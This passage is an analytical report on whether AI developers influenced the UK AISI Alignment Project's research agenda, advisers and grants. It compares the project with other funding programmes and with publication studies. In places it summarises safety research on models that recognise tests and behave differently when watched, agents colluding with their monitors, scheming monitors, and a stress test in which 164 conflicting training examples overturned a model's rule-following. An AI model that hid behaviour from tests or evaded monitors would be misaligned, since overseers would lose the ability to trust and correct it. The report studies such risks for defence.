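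The same area mentions Safeguarded AI, an approach that combines AI with mathematical models and formal proofs to give quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA, one of the Project's public backers, already had a programme of that name, and an ARIA specialist said at the launch that the Project and the programme would complement each other. The agenda could therefore match a backer's interests without any developer being involved, though the overlap alone does not show that ARIA asked for the topic to be included.

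Economists could easily have studied whether and when to build AI. Game theorists have long analysed arms races and agreements between rivals, and the same tools could help explain why developers hurry or how they might commit to a pause. In UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, however, the strategic players are nearly always AI systems. AISI suggested studying an AI that chooses what to reveal to a human, and how to prevent AI agents from colluding with the system that monitors them. It also suggested research into how AI systems might make credible commitments to one another, but not into how companies or governments might do so.

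Even so, UK AISI encouraged some awkward questions about its own favoured methods. It asked under what assumptions debate fails, and whether some ways of defining intelligence would make scalable oversight impossible. It also asked how best to balance reducing a model's risk of causing harm against keeping it useful. These questions could lead to findings that a developer would not like, but researchers would have to reach them by studying the AI system rather than the decision to build it.

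The application form asked each team to choose the priority area that fitted best. None of the eleven areas' titles mentions governance, international agreements or capability limits. A team with a method for verifying a pause could have chosen cryptography or game theory and argued that preventing a dangerous system from being trained also prevents its dangerous actions. AISI might have accepted this argument.

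The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that people whose ideas fell outside the eleven areas look at "others' lists and overviews", such as those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control. Two of the three lists came from developers, but of those only Anthropic was backing the fund. AISI may have chosen the lists because they were well known and detailed, but applicants looking to them for inspiration would still have found more of the research that developers already considered important.

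A fund for alignment research could reasonably leave the question of a pause to others, and the government had its own reasons to prefer this. If few of the funded projects concern pausing or capability limits, the wording of the two goals would be enough to explain that, whether or not a developer influenced the wording.

### OpenAI's statement and the order of events

OpenAI gave its $7.5 million through Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helped administer the grant. OpenAI said its money only paid for more "already-vetted, high-quality projects". The rules allowed every funder to score applications, but OpenAI's statement can still be accurate if it never scored any.

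The dates make that plausible.

| Step in the first round | Date | Companies publicly backing the fund |
|---|---|---|
| AISI publishes the call | 30 July 2025 | Anthropic, AWS |
| Expressions of interest close | 10 September 2025 | Anthropic, AWS |
| AISI announces its shortlist to applicants | 17 September 2025 (planned) | Anthropic, AWS |
| Full proposals close | 15 October 2025 | Anthropic, AWS |
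| Applicants learn the results | 5–19 November 2025 (planned) | Anthropic, AWS |
| Government announces the awards | February 2026 | Anthropic, AWS, OpenAI, Microsoft |

If AISI kept to its timetable, the panel had finished its work about three months before OpenAI and Microsoft were publicly named as backers. In that case, neither company's money could have altered the shortlist unless private talks had begun earlier, which the public dates don't rule out.

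Calling the projects "already-vetted" does not establish how the last few were chosen. OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects and the other funders' money for 48, so the extra 12 would come from the remaining 53 of the 101 full proposals. If the selection board had ranked all 101 before OpenAI committed its money, the next 12 on the list would have received grants, and OpenAI would have had no choice to make. If the board had only separated the fundable proposals from the rest, and more than 12 fundable ones remained, someone had to choose between them. OpenAI's statement implies that it did not take part in the choice. A ranked list from before the company's commitment would confirm this.

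OpenAI could also have looked at the kind of research in the pool before deciding to contribute. That would have left the process unchanged, but OpenAI would have contributed only because it found the portfolio acceptable. Over several rounds, officials might learn which portfolios attract donations, but there has been only one round so far.

Anthropic and AWS have no such defence based on timing, because they could have commented on the agenda and scored full proposals. The UK government's launch announcement includes supportive statements from both companies but no assurance like OpenAI's. In the AWS statement, John Davies, a managing director, said the company's credits would let researchers "run control experiments and stress test the safety of AI models". This is mostly lab-compatible work. The statement suggests what AWS expected its contribution to support, but it is not evidence that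 AWS objected to anything else.

In the same announcement, the government also invited more industry partners to join. Applicants in August 2025 might therefore have guessed that other developers would follow, but they could hardly have known which ones or how much each would give.

### The advisers' ties to developers

OpenAI had a connection to the fund well before it gave any money. Zico Kolter, one of the seven expert advisers named at the launch to help guide the fund's research focus, had joined the company's board in August 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). Transformer identified him as an OpenAI board member in its report on the launch, but AISI and the government listed him only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon University.

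Kolter has an oversight role at OpenAI as chair of its Safety and Security Committee. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, he has sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he can attend as an observer (Fortune, 2025). His job could make him more willing than most executives to support research that slows a release. It also gives him a duty to OpenAI, which can be a conflict of interest for an adviser even if he never acts on it.

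The seven advisers' interests do not all point in the same direction:

| Adviser | Relevant position | Connection to a developer or to the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | OpenAI board member |
| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | Works with a developer that did not back the fund |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | Runs one of the groups whose lists AISI recommended |
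| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal, Mila | His Scientist AI is a priority topic |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Simons Institute, UC Berkeley | Publicly favours provable guarantees |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | Publicly favours provable guarantees |
| Marcelo Mattar | New York University | Publicly supports a role for cognitive science |

At least one adviser appears to have helped write the agenda. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) lists "Buck", evidently Shlegeris, in its bylines. Bengio's influence is harder to trace, but the agenda mentions his approach by name, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. There is no comparable trace of Kolter or Levine, so the advisers whose own research is most visible in the agenda come from nonprofits.

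It is also unclear how much authority the advisers had. UK AISI gave them a guiding role, and in February 2026 the UK government described the fund as "led by" its advisory board. But under the published selection process, they have no formal part in scoring proposals or making awards. Their main opportunity to influence the fund would have been in setting priorities before any applications arrived.

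Paul Christiano has a similar tie. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. AISI's page on its advisers includes no recusal for Kolter. AISI may have made private arrangements, but applicants could not have relied on them without knowing about them.

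Ties can also develop through the fund's public backers. In 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a job at Anthropic and initially planned to keep both positions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA three days after the date of the letter, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). These events came months after the Alignment Project had made its awards, so they are no evidence that Anthropic influenced the awards. But checking only the companies on a list of funders would miss some relevant interests.

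### Whether any developer used its rights

The published rules do not establish whether a developer scored any applications. In its account of the first round, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned expert reviewers and a moderation board but no reviews by funders. This is weak evidence that funders did not review applications, because AISI was summarising months of work in a few sentences and had little reason to list every reviewer.

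AISI gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, so a rejected team could not have known whether it lost its place because of a funder's score or a weak method. For outsiders to check this, AISI would need to release the score sheets by funder, the names of the panel and board members, and any recusals.

Such records might clear the developers of interfering in selection, but they would not show whether the scoring clause had put anyone off applying.

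## What was funded, and how programmes without developer money compare

Of more than 800 applicants, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants, or about one in 13. A later notice from the UK AI Security Institute gives the total as over 60 projects and over £27 million. The first round therefore used up the money announced in February 2026, so a second round would have needed more.

AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees. AISI, CIFAR and the winners' institutions have described 11 projects, about 18 per cent of the 60, assuming AISI's total includes four Canadian awards. A research paper points to a probable twelfth.

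These projects are good examples of what the fund paid for, but a poor basis for estimating the share of each kind of research, because they are not a random sample. AISI chose three of them to illustrate the portfolio's range, CIFAR described all of its own projects, and universities decided whether to publicise a grant.

### The three projects that AISI featured

The UK AI Security Institute began with Scientist AI, a project from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. One part of the project tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. This should help a model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy undesirable behaviour from human writing. The other part is a pair of components that propose and check hypotheses. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

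Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the second project, which applies two branches of economics to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give self-interested parties a reason to behave well or reveal what they know, and information design is the study of what each party should be told. The team will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. It will also study "memory design". A developer can build a system that forgets, which an employer cannot do with a worker, and could then, for example, present the same choice many times without the system remembering it.

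The team has already produced related work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a paper from the same year by Bergemann and colleagues on how to encourage honesty and obedience in agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal settings during training. With today's optimisers, researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If this holds for large models, researchers could estimate in advance how likely different outcomes are, and perhaps steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The project will also test whether changing the attention blocks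 in transformers, the design behind most language models, speeds up training and improves performance, which a developer might want even if it had no interest in safety.

### The other identified projects

The four Canadian projects each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). They also get computing and expert support.

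Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate the risk of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. Developers already work on this problem. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* tested a few thousand queries, found that the highest risks followed a regular mathematical pattern, and used that pattern to forecast the worst case across millions of queries.

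Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, will study corrective training for models already in use. Such training might correct a model that learns to cheat at a task, for example, or drifts from its purpose without the user noticing, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute to which both researchers belong. Kong wants to find out whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety mechanism or whether models need more fundamental safeguards.

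Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto will use game theory to seek provable guarantees for settings where several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will generate training data from simulated particle physics. Because researchers know exactly how they produced this data, they can check whether a model has learned the underlying structure and how its learning changes with scale.

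Two awards went to groups that include Ben Van Roy of Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One group will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. The other, led by John Duchi, will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to Smolin, an economist in Toulouse, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University for "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust".

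The eleventh project concerns test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave well in a safety test and differently after release. Five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will work on the problem full time for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). They plan to release benchmarks, ways of detecting test awareness inside a model, and methods for reducing it.

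The probable twelfth project has already published results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It examines a method that trains a model on documents about how it should behave, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The models had to choose crews for trading ships, either by maximising profit or by following a charter of rules. The researchers trained one model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

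When the researchers replaced just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Baines and colleagues published the result and concluded that public evidence does not justify confidence that the method solves the hardest problems in alignment. They noted that their version may differ from what developers do in private.

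### How the projects sort

A developer could adopt the results of six of the 11 projects without delaying, capping or replacing its models. It could not do so for one project, and the other four are undecided. The probable twelfth project would also be undecided.

| Project | Leads | Class | Deciding consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision optimisation | Silverstein, Ganguli | Compatible | A developer could change its optimiser and keep its products |
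| Mechanism and information design | Bergemann, Morris | Compatible | The rules and memory settings apply to systems in use |
| Rare event risks | Jiang | Compatible | Developers could test existing models better |
| Simulated physics data | Kahn | Compatible | Developers could use the benchmark to study how models learn |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Duchi, Van Roy, Johari | Compatible | Developers could collect better training data |
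| Test awareness | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping | Compatible | The planned outputs are tests and corrective tools |
| Game-theoretic guarantees | Jin | Undecided | The conditions for a guarantee could be easy or impossible to meet |
| Corrective training after release | Kong | Undecided | The project could endorse the method or show that it is inadequate |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Van Roy | Undecided | The model could suggest a repair or count against current training |
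| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Smolin, Dworczak | Undecided | The title does not indicate what developers would have to change |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Incompatible | It would replace agents, unless a developer used only the checker |
| Alignment midtraining (probable award) | Baines, Bostock and colleagues | Undecided | A flaw in a training method may call for a patch or a halt |

Three of the projects classed as compatible could be classed differently. If test awareness proved impossible to remove, safety tests would be less informative, and governments might have grounds for delaying releases. A regulator could use Jiang's estimates to set a limit on acceptable risk. Bergemann and Morris hope to inform policymakers as well as developers, so their work could lead to rules that developers would rather avoid. All three still count as compatible because a developer could use the expected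 results and continue development. A stricter reader could move them to the undecided class, leaving only three compatible projects.

The findings of Van Roy's project may or may not suit developers. If catastrophic misalignment in the model comes from one feature of the reward signal, developers could change that feature. If it comes from any training that rewards success on long tasks, the finding would count against the agents that developers now sell.

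Between 55 and 91 per cent of the 11 projects are compatible, depending on how many of the undecided ones prove to be. Counting Scientist AI as an add-on would raise the upper figure to 100 per cent.

None of the 11 identified projects is about a pause or a capability limit, but 11 would be too few to rule out such awards even if they were a random sample. If five of the 60 winners worked on pausing, a random draw of 11 would miss all five about 35 per cent of the time. The full list could show whether any project's title mentions either subject.

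Projects within the fund can be compared by the source of their money, though the numbers are small. CIFAR supported the four Canadian projects, and the ELLIS Institute credits the British government's science department for funding its project. Of these five, three are compatible and two undecided. Of the other six, three are compatible, two undecided and one incompatible. The projects with a named public funder were therefore no less convenient for developers than the rest, contrary to what we would expect if company money simply pushed the fund toward research that suits developers.

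This comparison is weak, though, because all the projects came through a call with the same agenda. The science department is also AISI's parent, so it may appear in the announcement only because it issued the grant. And the funders could have divided up an agreed list for administrative reasons.

### Scientist AI as evidence against bias

LawZero's award is the best counterexample to the claim that developers kept inconvenient research out of the fund. Although the rules allowed Anthropic and AWS to score proposals, AISI made LawZero's approach a priority topic, funded it and featured it first. If either company could veto proposals and wanted to block work on alternative architectures, this was an obvious one to block.

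Critics can reasonably reply that Bengio advises the fund and is one of the best-known researchers in AI, so rejecting LawZero would have attracted attention that rejecting an unknown team would not. Awards to little-known groups with equally unusual designs would be stronger evidence of openness.

AISI also described the project in terms a developer could accept. It emphasised making future systems easier to supervise and less prone to manipulation, and did not suggest that companies should give up their current agents. A developer could adopt LawZero's method for tracking the reliability of data and ignore the larger ambition.

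An alternative architecture threatens a developer much less directly than a pause does. A company can decline to use Scientist AI, and would lose business only if customers or regulators came to prefer it. But a reliable way to detect secret training runs would help governments enforce a pause against a company's wishes. A developer could therefore welcome or at least tolerate LawZero's project while opposing research on enforcement. The award is strong evidence that there is no general ban on funding rival designs, but only weak evidence against a bias over research on pausing.

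### What other funders left out

If developer money explained the missing research, funding calls without that money should include more of it. Few of these calls closely match the Alignment Project, but several cover related topics.

| Programme | Named funders | Scope | Pause or capability limit | Alternative architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Public bodies, philanthropies, investors and technology companies | Preventing dangerous actions by AI systems | No priority area; none in 11 identified awards | Scientist AI invited and funded |
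| Open Philanthropy technical call | Open Philanthropy | 21 areas of technical safety | No listed area | Transparent architectures listed, with a high bar |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK public bodies | Resilience of infrastructure and society | No such title among 20 awards | No such title among 20 awards |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA, a public agency | Safety guarantees from mathematical models and proofs | Outside its main approach | Close to its main approach |
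| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several philanthropic partners | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content | No such title among 11 awards | No such title among 11 awards |

The closest match in subject is the 2025 call by Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It named no developer as a funder, although some philanthropists who pay for AI safety research have stakes in AI companies.

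Open Philanthropy marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites, including tests of AI control, attempts to make models misbehave, and practical uses of interpretability. Most work of this kind would be lab-compatible. For example, Ohio State's data analytics institute reports that the computer scientist Huan Sun received two grants under the call, one to study how AI agents that operate computers can go against a user's intentions even when the instructions are harmless (TDAI, 2025). A developer selling such agents would have an obvious use for the findings.

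Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for three areas and encouraged undecided applicants to avoid them: more transparent architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A funder without developer money was therefore more discouraging about alternative architectures than the co-funded Alignment Project. But Open Philanthropy did not require a new architecture to compete with mainstream models, provided that the team aimed to match at least Pythia, a family of models made for research.

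The expertise of a funder's staff may explain more of these choices than the source of its money. Officials can slant a funding call towards the areas their staff know without consulting a company. Open Philanthropy wrote that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and did not claim that those areas were objectively the most important. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* similarly attributes much of the uneven detail in AISI's agenda to what its alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on so far, which is why the agenda has so many questions on debate and scalable oversight.

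AISI's Systemic Safety Grants differ more in subject but are more fully documented, because UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists every award. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed these 82, and AISI chose 20. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the evaluation.

The funded projects included work on AI in courts, hospitals and hazardous industries, and on disinformation during security incidents. Some considered people whom developers might overlook. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London studied what workplaces need to counter AI risks, and the programme also supported risk training for union workers. This public fund reached beyond the developers' usual concerns, but it funded work on how society could withstand AI that companies were already deploying,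 and no project title mentions stopping or capping development.

The project most relevant to enforcing a limit may be C3Infer, by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London, on confidential and certified computing for AI. Governments that had agreed to a limit might want such computing to certify what a data centre was running without seeing a company's secrets. AISI listed such work under the security of AI infrastructure, so any use in enforcing a limit would be incidental.

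### A fund paid for by developers

The AI Safety Fund, at the other end of the comparison, is backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Several charities and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund began in late 2023 and has more than $10 million in total.

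The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over, so the developers' association now manages a fund that supports research on their models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security.

In its second group of grants, the fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million. Seven have titles about measuring what models can do, how people perform with them, or how attackers could exploit them. For example, SecureBio would test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The other four are about monitoring for scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals), detecting biological threats, overseeing groups of agents, and using sanctions to regulate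 such groups. The titles suggest that a developer could adopt nearly all of this work without changing its plans.

The Alignment Project's 11 identified awards look quite different. They include abstract theory of misalignment, information economics and a proposed alternative to agents. If Anthropic had steered the public fund towards the kind of work it supports through the Forum, we would expect more tests and less theory. The comparison cannot rule out some influence, because the AI Safety Fund asked specifically for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content, and those requests could account for most of the difference. A developer might also use an industry fund for immediate needs and a public one for longer-term research.

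### How much the comparison can explain

Research on pausing is also missing from the listed areas or awards of programmes without developer money, so co-funding cannot fully explain its absence. One ordinary explanation is that programmes separate technical research from governance. Open Philanthropy directed applicants with other ideas to separate calls on AI governance and on evaluating capabilities. A proposal for an international halt would fit the governance call better, and the evaluation work could support a capability limit. The omission from the technical call is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy opposed such research.

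British public funding had no equally obvious place for research on a pause. The Alignment Project was open to governance researchers only if their work fitted its goals, and the Systemic Safety Grants concerned AI already entering society. AISI's Challenge Fund accepted topics outside its priority areas, but it was mainly about security. A team studying a pause could have argued for funding from any of these schemes, but it would not have clearly fitted any of them. AISI names no developer among the funders of the Systemic Safety Grants or the Challenge Fund, so this gap probably has causes besides company money.

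For the Challenge Fund, the UK AI Security Institute asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which could reduce overlap with developers' work. The five first-stage criteria for the Alignment Project included innovation but no such requirement. A strict version of the requirement would favour topics that developers neglect, whoever funded the grants.

Treating the other programmes as independent comparisons is also a problem, because the same people and institutions appear in several of them. Schmidt Sciences supports both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. Ganguli, who won an Alignment Project award, was among the recipients of $16.6 million in alignment grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Baines and colleagues credit both Coefficient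 Giving and the Alignment Project.

Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it limits what funding records can show. If developers shape the whole field by hiring its graduates and deciding which models outsiders can study, researchers would bring similar proposals to every funder, whether or not it takes company money. Comparing programmes with and without that money can therefore detect the effect of a developer's contribution to one fund, but not an influence that all the funds share.

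### Who works on halting or capping AI

Some researchers do study how a halt to advances in AI capabilities might work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, has offered a project on this through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The project's leader, Aaron Scher, wants to work out how to monitor AI chip production under an international agreement to halt. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a country that could make them in secret might evade the agreement. The project is meant to produce guidance for governments and international institutions.

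This is clearly incompatible research under the three-class test, and it is being done outside the public programmes. In this form it is small, a single mentor's project, whereas the average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000. Its size does not indicate how much MIRI or its donors spend on the subject overall. But the project shows that a team could have proposed concrete work on a halt, so a lack of research ideas does not explain why AISI had no such proposals.

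The same SPAR programme included a project led by David Africa, then at AISI, on training models to resist flattery and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Both projects relied on newcomers' time, and newcomers interested in AI safety could have chosen either. In a grant programme, by contrast, a researcher who wants to study chip monitoring has to persuade a funder that the topic fits the call.

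Capability limits are easier to connect with existing funding, because a rule can't forbid models above a certain level until someone can test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developers' own AI Safety Fund pays for such tests, and Open Philanthropy separately invited proposals for better ones. Governments would also have to choose a threshold and check that nobody secretly crossed it. Developers have good reasons to pay for the tests, because they can use the results to manage their own releases, but much weaker reasons to pay for enforcement.

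Whether the Alignment Project could be found biased would depend heavily on what researchers proposed, and AISI has not published the roughly 740 rejected applications. Suppose the full list of winners included no project on pausing. If only five of the 800 applications had been on that subject, each with the average 7.5 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about two times in three without any bias. If there had been 40, all would fail only about 4 per cent of the time, and an investigator would have good reason to ask for the score sheets.

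## Publication studies of AI and social media research

Funders can keep rejected proposals private, but anyone can read published papers. Several teams have searched these papers for signs of industry influence. The most detailed of their studies is about social media rather than AI.

### Company and university research compared

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A model also sorted these papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts.

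The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The companies gave little attention to policy and governance, which would include most work on a pause, and left ethics and bias largely to the universities. Overall, though, a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, about 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent at the universities.

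Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms that appear after release. They found such words in 4 per cent of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of university papers (217 of 3,578). These totals are smaller than the number of papers collected because the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

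| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
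| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The overall gap is less than two percentage points. If the companies had covered these topics at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers in just over five years instead of 67. University researchers have no product to protect, yet they rarely study these topics either. A public fund that supported only academics and took no money from developers might therefore neglect these topics too.

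Developers may still be partly responsible for the universities' neglect. Anyone studying harms after release needs records of how people use a system and how it fails, which companies hold and seldom share. If this is the main obstacle, a firewall around a fund's selection panel would change little, and better access to data would change more. Strauss and colleagues also sorted papers by the authors' employers, not by who funded the work. Companies may have funded some of the university papers, which would make the two groups look more alike.

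Strauss and colleagues blame ideas as well as commercial incentives. In their view, people who worry about existential risk see the model itself as the source of danger, and so pay less attention to how companies use it. They argue that this outlook shaped the companies' research and later reached university centres at Berkeley and Stanford. A shared outlook could lead companies and universities to do similar research even if the companies did not fund the universities.

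Including accuracy makes the gap between companies and universities look smaller. It is the only topic on which companies had a clear lead, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is also a better product. Without it, the shares would be roughly 3 per cent for companies and 5 per cent for universities. The keyword search also picked up many papers that were not safety research. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical papers were, and many of the rest may simply have applied a model to banking or health care. Attention to the risks in these areas was therefore probably even lower than the headline figures.

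Most of these neglected topics are awkward for developers but compatible with their plans. For example, a company could adopt a better test for flattery and keep selling the same model. The comparison therefore suggests that companies avoid publishing on some commercial liabilities, but it provides little evidence about research on pausing development or limiting capabilities.

The data end in March 2025, so they also miss some recent changes. Anthropic's research page now lists 30 posts by a team that studies effects on individuals and society, compared with 50 on alignment and 35 on interpretability (Anthropic's *Research*). Posts vary too much in length and importance for these counts to measure effort. But according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team has interviewed nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, and it offers outside researchers a dataset on how people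 use the company's model. The dataset provides the kind of access that Strauss and colleagues wanted, although Anthropic still decides what to release.

### What companies were expected to neglect

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict which safety topics companies would leave to others. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by hand into research areas, using a language model as a check. They also considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

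| Research area | Papers | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | No large decline |
| Interpretability | 19 | No large decline |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large decline |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
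| Safety by design | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Continued neglect |
| AI control | 0 | Some growth |

The first four areas accounted for 86 per cent of the papers. Human feedback shows how the incentives work. Researchers first developed training on people's ratings as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to offend, so companies had a strong reason to pursue it.

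Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue neglecting three areas. The first was safety by design, which includes formal proofs of safety and other alternatives to today's training methods. They thought such work was unlikely to improve products soon and the resulting systems might at first be less capable. The second was model organisms, simple AI systems that researchers build to show deception or other bad behaviour. Companies might fear that these demonstrations would alarm the public, encourage regulation, or help a court find that they had known about a danger. The third was the safety of interacting AI systems, where it can be hard to tell whose system caused an accident.

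Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up AI control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and Irving has since written that OpenAI and Anthropic deployed control monitors. The 2024 count found no company papers in this area, so the absence of such papers was a poor guide to whether companies would accept the research.

The forecast about bad publicity looks less secure. Anthropic now publishes reports of misbehaviour by its own models, including an October 2026 account of unintended actions during tests and internal use (Anthropic's *Alignment*). These reports show that a developer may publish embarrassing findings once there are incidents to explain, but they do not refute the forecast about model organisms, because they describe real incidents rather than demonstrations built for research.

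Public and joint funds have also paid for work in two of the neglected areas. The Alignment Project funded Scientist AI, which is a form of safety by design, and Jin's research on guarantees for groups of AI agents. The AI Safety Fund, backed largely by developers, chose two projects on groups of agents. This fits the argument that companies may pay outsiders for useful research that they are slow to do themselves. But research on groups of agents would mostly help developers sell agents safely, so paying for it does not show that they would fund research that could stop them.

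The forecast did not cover one change in interpretability research. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team is also exploring new ways to describe how models think.

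Lindsey gave safety reasons for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team also wants to find out what models were "thinking" during real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on people and computer systems.

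Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and test by experiment. Two of the three companies in the 2024 study have therefore moved their interpretability research towards nearer-term work. We would expect this shift from companies under Aghion and colleagues' economic model, but also if they sincerely believed that dangerous systems were close, so we cannot infer their motive from the shift alone.

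Counting papers by category can miss changes within a category. Anthropic could publish as many interpretability papers as before, and a table like the one above would show no change, even though the team had largely moved away from its original goal. A count of public grants would have the same weakness. If a future alignment fund supported interpretability at a steady rate but chose only work with a payoff within 18 months, an analyst would have to read the proposals to notice. Even then, the analyst could not assume that a co-funder had caused the change, because the companies changed direction without any public fund being involved.

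The 2024 study had other limits. It excluded unpublished work, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research, such as methods for resisting attacks, secret. Delaney and colleagues also left out technical research on AI governance, which would include most work on verifying a pause. They therefore could not measure how much companies neglected ways of limiting AI development, although they could identify neglected ways of making AI safe.

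### Citations of industry-funded papers

Companies can influence a field by funding outside researchers' papers as well as through papers by their own staff. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied the funding and citations of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, as recorded in the Scopus database. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the category is broader than the "Big Tech" of the title.

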